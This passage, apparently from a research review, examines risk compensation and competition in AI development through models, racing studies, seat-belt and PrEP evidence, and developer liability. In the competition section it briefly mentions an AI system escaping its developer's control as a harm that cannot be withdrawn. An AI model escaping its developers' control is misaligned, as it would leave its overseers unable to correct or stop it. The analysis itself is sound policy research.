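Once the company reaches the cap, it can't respond to more safety work by adding capability, so the chance of survival rises again. Without the cap, it would have chosen *C* = 9 at *S* = 10, and the chance of survival would have fallen to 41%. With the cap, the chance of survival recovers slowly, returning to 99% only when *S* reaches about 300, which is 75 times the amount at which survival was lowest.

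Aircraft seem to have followed this U-shaped path. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile and so led to more crashes. Once aircraft were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on any given flight. Airlines had little reason to take more risks in response, since Trammell thinks reckless flying would save passengers only a little money on tickets and the few minutes spent on the safety video. The comparison is a little loose, because it uses total crashes for the first stage and crashes per flight for the second. Total crashes fall only if the crash rate per flight falls faster than the number of flights grows.

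The sharp turn at the cap is artificial, as Trammell acknowledges. Making aircraft 1% safer probably makes pilots very slightly less careful, or leads people to fly slightly more. A more realistic model would have some compensation at every level of safety, but much less near the cap.

The figures also depend on the formula for survival. One reader of Trammell's post objected that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe at all. If the chance of survival is instead 1 − *C*²/*S*, the first small steps beyond *C* = 0 are almost harmless. With *k* = 1, raising *S* from 5 to 16 then doubles capability from 1 to 2, but survival falls only from 80% to 75%. The increase in capability still more than offsets the safety gain, but by much less.

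Another of Trammell's formulas, *S*/(*C* + *S*), makes the drop in survival more abrupt. Once *S* exceeds *k*, more capability is always better for the company, so it goes straight to the capability cap. With a cap of 3, the chance of survival drops from 100% to about 25% as *S* passes 1, then climbs to 77% at *S* = 10. The U-shape remains, but without a cap the company would never stop increasing capability, so Trammell's claim that all the earlier results hold for this formula is not quite true.

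A government could also set the cap. If a rule held *C* at 1, the chance of survival would be 78% at *S* = 4 and 90% at *S* = 10, compared with 47% and 74% in the table. Trammell therefore suggests combining safety work with such a limit.

### When more accidents are a bad bargain

The last column of the table rises in every row, even where survival falls. The company can always keep capability unchanged and enjoy the extra safety, so it changes capability only if it prefers the result. More people die in air crashes now than in 1903, but few would give up flying to prevent those deaths. A rise in accidents therefore does not prove that anyone has miscalculated or is worse off.

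This trade is a bad one if other people bear the harm. Suppose the public gets the same benefit from capability as the company but values life without the technology at 10 rather than 1, perhaps because the public cares about future generations and the company does not. The public's expected payoff is 10 at *S* = 1, then drops to 6.7 at *S* = 2 and 6.1 at *S* = 4, and recovers to 9.6 at *S* = 10. The public gains from the safety work only once *S* passes about 11, whereas the company gains at every *S* above 1.

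Extra safety work can also leave the company worse off by its own standards if the company misjudges the danger. Suppose it believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − 1. At *S* = 0.5, it still chooses *C* = 0, and its payoff is 1. At *S* = 1, it chooses *C* = 1, so the true chance of survival is 37% and its true expected payoff falls to 0.74.

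Trammell points out that this kind of uniform overconfidence does not change whether safety work helps or hurts survival, but overrating each improvement makes compensation stronger. For example, a company might judge the risk correctly at *S* = 1 but believe that doubling safety work allows four times as much capability at the same risk, when the true figure is two. At *S* = 2 it would choose *C* = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival would be 22% instead of 61%.

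It is hard to say which problem matters more in AI. Trammell expects people who work on capabilities to care less about the distant future, on average, than people who work on safety. A reader replied that the two groups want much the same things and mainly disagree about how large the risk is. If so, better evidence about the danger would help more than it would if companies understood the danger and did not mind imposing it on others.

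Another reader raised a more basic objection. Compensation happens only when people are holding back from something they want because it is dangerous. The reader doubted that AI developers were holding back much, and thought it plausible that they never would. In the model, such companies are already at the cap, so safety work can only help.

Trammell largely agreed about the present, but saw a good chance that this would change once companies could build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks. That exchange took place in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Capability is not the same as restraint, though. A company shows restraint if it has a valuable system that it would release tomorrow if the system were safer. For that company, better safeguards bring the release forward. For a company that would have released the system anyway, they simply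 make the release safer. (Competition can strengthen compensation, because a small lead may decide who wins.)

### Seat belts

Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules in the United States. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these rules from the mid to late 1960s required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of the rate without the rules and found no benefit. There were more accidents, but they were less deadly for the people inside the cars. The figures suggested that the rules had saved some occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths.

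That would be full compensation, and it would also have shifted part of the harm to people who never wore a belt. Peltzman no longer defends the method. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "primitive" and says that a student who handed it in today would have to redo it. He does defend the underlying idea, and says that critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not its existence. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

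National figures are a weak test because the rules applied to the whole country at once, while much else was changing. Seat-belt laws provide a better one because American states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. To look for compensation, they separated deaths of people in cars from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so pedestrian deaths should rise if belts make drivers careless.

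People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make it look as though belts cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Laws that let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt raised usage by about 22 percentage points, and laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else raised it by about 11. Greater use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Some earlier studies had linked belt use to more deaths, but the link disappeared after this correction.

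Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national usage from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the federal estimate was 5,536. The gap may arise because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and have fewer crashes in which a belt could protect them, so it does not show that belts made people drive carelessly.

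Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. The stricter laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. The main results showed no detectable change in deaths among people outside cars. A few alternative versions showed an increase, including most of those that gave populous states more weight and looked at states that had tightened an existing law. Some compensation is therefore possible.

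Full compensation is much less likely. In the period that Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them died each year. A 5% cut in deaths in cars is 1,750 lives a year, after allowing for any extra crashes that killed people in cars. Deaths outside cars would have had to rise by 35% to cancel that gain, and such a rise would be hard to miss.

Trammell warns that compensation can be slow to appear, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. Studies that cover only a year or two could therefore miss it. But in one analysis by Anderson and colleagues, deaths among people in cars fell by about 5% in the year a strict law took effect, and the reduction grew to almost 9% after four years or more. If drivers were slowly becoming more reckless, the benefit should have shrunk.

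Drivers can also adjust quickly. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% and then returned to normal after six weeks, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). The roads had not become safer. Drivers were presumably more careful until they got used to the change.

The evidence on other safety devices is less reassuring than the evidence on seat belts. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, mention their earlier finding, with a colleague, that drivers appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also explain why the usual measurements can miss such a response. Crash tests suggested that belts cut the risk of death by 45%, but they don't measure whether people drive faster when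 belted. Police reports cover only people who crashed. A device could make each crash less deadly but cause so many more crashes that deaths rose, and it would still look like a success in a study of police reports.

### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids some of these problems. The cars are similar, belts are compulsory, races rarely take place in the wet, and the same drivers return to the same tracks each year. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used race and accident records from NASCAR, the main American stock-car organisation. The records ran from 1972 to 1993, as Building Speed reports, and showed that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. The result also held in a separate check on five drivers with long careers, so a changing mix of drivers is less likely to explain it.

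More reckless driving clearly offset only part of the safety gain here. If 2% more reckless driving means 2% more accidents, and each accident is 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by about 8%. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) also reports more accidents but fewer total injuries, so "backfires" is a poor description of the result.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared NASCAR races before and after a rule required drivers to wear head-and-neck restraints. The rule nearly eliminated serious injuries among drivers, according to a passage that Econlib quotes. But accidents per race increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews. Drivers kept most of the benefit and passed some of the new risk to others, so counting only injured drivers would overstate how much the rule improved safety.

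According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, changes that made Formula One cars safer between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers compensated by taking more risks.

Trammell's model suggests why racing drivers respond more strongly to safer cars than commuters do. Driving as fast as the car allows would save a commuter only a few minutes, so most commuters already get nearly all the benefit they can from speed. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. If only fear of injury holds that driver back, a safer car is a good reason to go faster.

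### A pill that prevents HIV

In medicine, researchers can randomly assign who gets protection. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Doctors worried that users would feel protected and have riskier sex. Early trials could not show whether this happened, because participants did not know if they were taking the drug or a placebo, and so had good reason to stay careful.

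*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial without a placebo at 13 clinics in England. The trial assigned 544 men who have sex with men either to start PrEP at once or to wait a year. The men knew which group they were in, so the result would include the effect of any change in behaviour. Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second. Adjusted for time in the study, PrEP reduced infections by 86%. The three infected men had probably either caught HIV before starting the drug or stopped taking it.

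Some of the men on PrEP seemed to take more risks, but McCormack and colleagues found no difference between the groups in other sexually transmitted infections, which PrEP does not prevent. The men who waited to start PrEP caught HIV at more than seven times the rate of the men on it, so extra risk-taking would have cancelled the whole benefit only if the men on PrEP had been exposed to HIV roughly seven times as much as they were.

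Studies outside trials have found more signs of riskier behaviour. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes one review of 18 studies, most of them randomised trials, that found no link between PrEP and changes in sexual behaviour. It also describes a review of 16 studies of men who knew they were taking the drug, and most of those studies found an increase in sex without condoms. One would expect this difference if people took more risks only when they were confident they were protected.

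Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning risk compensation*, followed 1,326 users of PrEP, medication that prevents HIV, in the Copenhagen region. Recorded cases of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis more than doubled after people started PrEP, from 35 to 81 per 100 people a year. Much of the increase came from more frequent testing, but the rate was still 35% higher after adjustment for testing and age. PrEP could have led people to take more risks, or people could have started PrEP when they were already taking more risks.

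But the increase began 10 to 20 weeks before people took the first pill, so the drug can hardly have started it. von Schreeb and colleagues concluded that people seek PrEP during risky periods of their lives, though their data do not rule out compensation as well. In Denmark, a recent infection could qualify someone for PrEP, which inflates the infection rate before treatment. When they left out the six months before each person started, the adjusted rate was 91% higher on the drug. That comparison probably overstates the increase, because it excludes real infections.

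The English trial enrolled only men who had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again. Fear of HIV was not holding them back much, so they had little restraint to give up. The trial excluded men who had always used condoms because of HIV, and they might respond quite differently.

### What the measurements leave out

In the research on driving, racing and PrEP, compensation is usually partial or too small to detect. Peltzman's original study and the Formula One figures show full compensation, but Peltzman has disowned his study's method. Reports of more than full compensation are rarer. Cohen and Einav list a few older studies that associated seat belts or belt laws with more deaths or more fatal accidents, but reverse causation probably explains the results based on belt use. Trammell also expects compensation to be partial in most cases.

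Yet nearly all of these studies looked at people who were already doing something dangerous, comparing drivers with and without seat belts, or men at high risk of HIV with and without PrEP. In the model, survival falls most sharply when a technology first becomes safe enough to use, and the extra accidents come from activity that would not otherwise have taken place, so researchers can't count them by studying experienced drivers.

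Trammell gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because the danger puts most people off. If chemists made it as safe as alcohol, each dose would be much less deadly, but so many more people might take it that total deaths would rise. A trial that gave the safer version only to existing users would probably still find that it saved lives. Seat belts are therefore a reasonable guide only when people already use a technology almost as much as they want to, rather than avoiding it out of fear.

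## What does competition between developers do to precaution?

The lone company in Trammell's model took risks because it wanted what a more capable system could do. A company with a rival has another reason to take them, since the developer with the better system may win the market or a war.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, faced this problem in 1942, when some feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes the memoir of Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, who at first thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Compton later settled on about three in a million as the highest acceptable risk. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" and notes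 that an early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated.

Trammell's model extends easily to include a rival, here with invented numbers. Two developers choose capabilities *C1* and *C2*, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−(*C1* + *C2*)/*S*), where *S* is the safety work available to both. Without a disaster, one developer wins a prize worth 1 and the other gets nothing. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total capability. If there is a disaster, each loses 1.

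A developer without a rival would win the prize anyway, so it would stop at *C* = 0 and run no risk. With a rival, the first developer's expected payoff is

exp(−(*C1* + *C2*)/*S*) × [*C1*/(*C1* + *C2*) + 1] − 1.

Identical developers choose the same capability, so setting the derivative to zero gives *C* = *S*/6 for each. The chance of disaster is then 1 − exp(−1/3), or 28%, and each developer's expected payoff is about 0.07. If both had stayed at zero capability and tossed a coin for the prize, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5. But a developer that stayed at zero alone would be certain to lose the prize to a rival with any capability at all.

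### Teams racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work on AI races builds on this model. Each team has a random capability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety, whatever precautions the losers took.

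A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The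 gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and now has a more dangerous AI. The two are equal when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and if that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, whereas losing gives it an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team stays behind if losing is at least as good, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is at most *Δ*/*e*. For a leader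 with a lead of 0.2 and a bitter rival (*e* = 1), that limit is 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles it to 0.4.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the fewest precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
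|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With the importance of ability (*µ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

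In all three cases, the most capable team wins. It would also have won if every team had taken full precautions, so the teams run these risks without changing who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Ignorance is the safest condition in their model, which suggests that teams should sometimes keep their progress secret, but Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can also hinder trust. The result may not hold in other models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

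### Whether another rival makes things worse

Polborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. In Polborn's model, a single developer is safest and two rivals are most dangerous, but adding more rivals beyond two makes every developer less reckless.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, so a team in a crowded race has less to fear from its own carelessness, because it will probably lose. In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a working system, and a disaster happens if any of them exceeds an unknown limit. A developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's therefore faces all of the extra danger, whether or not it wins. Its gain from doing so shrinks as the field grows, since a small advantage is less likely to decide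 a contest among many. With *N* developers, the effect on its chance of winning is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five.

Polborn's formula implies that two is the worst number of rivals only if the gain from winning, rather than surviving as a loser, is smaller than the loss from a disaster. If the gain is larger, three rivals are worse than two. But when a slight technical lead almost settles the contest, all the developers drop their restrictions, even if they value winning far less than they fear disaster.

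Polborn also finds that all developers end up equally reckless. The most reckless developer sets the level of danger, so a developer that is more careful than that rival gives up some chance of winning without reducing the danger. Complete recklessness by all is therefore always a possible equilibrium, although safer ones may also exist. (Anthropic's argument that one company's pause might leave the world less safe rests on similar reasoning.) How safe the developers can be depends only on the one that most wants to win. This makes Polborn's result about the number of developers less comforting, since each newcomer might be more reckless than anyone already in the race.

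Polborn has since co-written a model in which more firms do raise the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. For the same reason, firms have a motive to ask for regulation that binds all of them. A firm that can credibly promise to go slowly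 may also help itself, because in this model its rivals respond by slowing down too.

Competition can even make companies wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gains market share, which can push both into releasing too early. But a release also reveals whether the technology is safe. If the two systems are very similar and private tests are unreliable, each company would like the other to go first, and there may be fewer early releases than would be best for the two combined. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. That assumption may hold for a faulty chatbot, but not for a system that escapes its developer's control.

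Polborn's assumption about who can cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI, because several companies have powerful systems at the same time, and a company's model could do harm even if the company lost the race. It is less clear whether a merger would make the race safer, because that depends on the size of the prize and the character of the company that disappears.

### Sharing a safety discovery

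Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned the safety-performance tradeoff model of Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe (2022) into a web app, introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and explain it to every company, but some years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

In the model, each company chooses between a safer system and a more powerful one, much as an investor chooses between lower risk and higher returns. As in Trammell's model, a safety discovery lets a company build a more powerful system at the same risk. Here, a company that keeps the added safety instead may lose to a rival that builds the more powerful system, so competition can eliminate the discovery's entire safety benefit.

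The two developers in the earlier illustration behave this way. When *S* is 6, each chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of disaster is 28%. If a discovery raises *S* to 12, they could keep their capability at 1 and cut the risk to 15%. Instead, each doubles its capability to 2, and the risk stays at 28%. Their expected payoff also stays at 0.07, because the prize has not grown and neither has moved ahead of the other. Trammell's lone company, by contrast, always gained from extra safety work, whatever happened to the risk.

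The discovery helps once the companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. This boundary works like the cap in Trammell's model. If it lies at a capability of 3, the developers reach it when *S* is 18, and the risk falls to 15% when *S* is 36. A safety discovery therefore helps most when the companies using it care little about safety, because they are probably already at the boundary. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety research might lead to technology that moves the boundary outwards, in which case the companies would again partly compensate for the added safety.

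Total risk can also rise. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because the discovery would have to work at every level of performance and the contest would have to take a particular mathematical form. In the illustration, a small change is enough to make total risk rise. If each developer already has one unit of harmless capability that counts towards winning, each adds *S*/6 − 1 units of dangerous capability.

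| Safety work (*S*) | Dangerous capability, each | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 1 | 15% |
| 24 | 3 (the boundary) | 22% |
| 48 | 3 | 12% |

The risk rises and then falls, as it did for Trammell's lone company. The illustration assumes that safety work reduces the danger of a very capable system by the same proportion as that of a modest one. If a safety discovery stopped working on more capable systems, the developers would have less reason to build them.

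States face similar problems. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a government would deploy a military or other security technology before learning how to control its dangers. They find that when the competitors are not using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer.

Hostility between developers makes the race more dangerous, but it also reduces how much safety work is needed before further work lowers the risk. Suppose the developers in the original illustration dislike each other enough that each loses 0.5 if the other wins. Each then chooses a capability of 0.3 × *S*, so they reach the boundary at *S* = 10 instead of 18. Until then, their risk is 45%, compared with 28% for the less hostile pair. Once *S* passes 10, further safety work makes the hostile pair safer because they cannot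 raise capability any further. The less hostile pair can still respond by raising capability, so its risk does not start to fall until *S* passes 18.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that helping the weaker state catch up can also either raise or lower the shared risk. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it adds a second source of danger. If they are very hostile and close in ability, the weaker state will cut corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Deciding whether to share technology with a rival therefore requires judging how desperate the rival is.

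### Cheaper computing power

Governments have more control over computer chips than over companies' attitudes to risk. Jensen and colleagues examine how the price of computing power, or "compute", affects safety. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance determines the chance of winning. In the main version, each developer can independently cause a disaster that harms them all.

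Jensen and colleagues write a developer's performance as *p* = *B* × *Xp*^*β* and the odds that it avoids a disaster as *s* = *A* × *Xs*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*), where *Xp* and *Xs* are the amounts of compute it uses for performance and safety. *A* and *B* are constants, *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance rise with the compute used for each, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. For identical developers, they find that cheaper compute lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller.

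Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. Compute becomes cheaper, and the developer doubles the amount it uses for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, a 74% chance, because the added capability raises the risk more than the extra safety work lowers it. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%. In a real race the developers would also change how they divide their compute, but the odds would move in the same direction.

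Nobody knows the value of *θ* for advanced AI. It might be low for products that customers will buy only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars. It might be high if the most capable systems are the hardest to understand. The number of firms may matter too. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it makes development more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

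A government could also make compute cheaper for one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy may do harm by tempting the others to cut back on safety to catch up. For the same reason, subsidising a developer only slightly more cautious than its rivals can backfire. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing prices is not a very promising policy, and suggests offering discounts to developers that pass a safety audit. The model leaves out the enormous power that one company would gain from a subsidy big enough to remove all competition.

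### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that developers calculate their best response to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing against one other participant.

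In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

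Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even in the most dangerous group. In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points, allowing for a 10% chance of a setback. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

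From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, had no detectable effect on how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers had predicted an effect in both cases.

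The finding in the title came from an unplanned analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. Of the four main regressions that included a player's position in the race, only one showed a statistically significant link between being behind and choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048), and it applied to cases where both players had just chosen Safe. In two of the others, the estimate had the opposite sign. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because every Unsafe choice moves a player forward, so people who are reckless from the start tend to be in front.

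There is better evidence that people copied their opponents. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the models' prediction that recklessness by one developer leads to recklessness by another. But the link was less than half as strong, and just short of significance, in Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. They caution against treating any of these links as causal.

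The participants were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, while real AI companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and their decisions unfold over years. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is that a developer's failure would hurt everyone else. People might be either more or less careful with other people's lives than with their own winnings.

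Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Some might have chosen Unsafe just as often without one, since it paid more in every round. A direct test would give a second group the same choices and risks but no rivals, and each person would win the prize by reaching a fixed number of steps.

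## What happens when developers would not pay for the damage they cause?

Unlike the players in the experiment, an AI developer could cause a disaster that mostly harms other people. The usual legal remedy for moral hazard in this strict sense is liability, which makes whoever causes a harm compensate the victims. But a company cannot fully compensate them if the damages exceed its assets. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

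### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose an AI disaster would do 100 billion dollars of damage, and the developer has assets of 10 billion. The developer could cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1% by spending 0.5 billion a year. The precaution would save society an average of 1 billion a year, twice what it costs. But a disaster would bankrupt the developer and leave the victims to bear the other 90 billion. The precaution would therefore save the developer only 1% of 10 billion, or 0.1 billion a year, so the developer skips it.

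In general, let *d* be the drop in the chance of disaster, *L* the damage, *A* the developer's assets and *c* the cost of the precaution. Society gains from the precaution if

*d* × *L* > *c*,

but the developer gains only if

*d* × min(*L*, *A*) > *c*.

Here, the developer would need more than 50 billion in assets before the precaution paid.

When a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If those profits were worth another 60 billion, the precaution would save the owners 0.7 billion a year and they would pay for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which wanting to stay in business can make a company more careful. But a company that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident may cut safety spending for the same reason. Studies find more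 workplace injuries or less safe products at companies with thin profit margins, though tight budgets alone could explain that.

The possibility of bankruptcy also makes precautions slightly cheaper for the developer, because if a disaster bankrupted it, some of the money it spent on them would have gone to the victims anyway. This matters little when disasters are rare, since at a 1% chance of disaster the discount is about 1%.

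Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental damage. One of them, on oil and gas drilling, also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

To see which AI developers might be judgment-proof, Trout asked whether they could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. The leading start-ups have grown a lot since then. But the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can pay, and an AI disaster could cost much more, so a company that could easily pay $20 billion might still be judgment-proof against a loss of $1 trillion.

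Trout doubts that this is the industry's main problem. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars, or even 80 billion, in cash for accidents, because they are in a race that they believe will decide the future of humanity. This is only an intuition, but it fits the models of competition, in which developers risk their own survival as well as other people's.

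If a technology caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay or be compensated, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no further reason to prevent it. The developer's owners and staff would die too, which does give them a reason to be careful. But if there were 5,000 of them, their lives would be less than a millionth of those at stake.

### Rescue, caps and immunity

Governments can further reduce the developer's share of the loss. The table uses the same disaster and the same precaution, which costs $0.5 billion a year.

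| Developer's position | Expected cost to it if disaster strikes | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay for all the damage | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| Has 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Has 10 billion and an even chance of a full rescue | 5 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Has 10 billion, but the law caps its liability at 2 billion | 2 billion | 0.02 billion |
| Has legal immunity | 0 | 0 |

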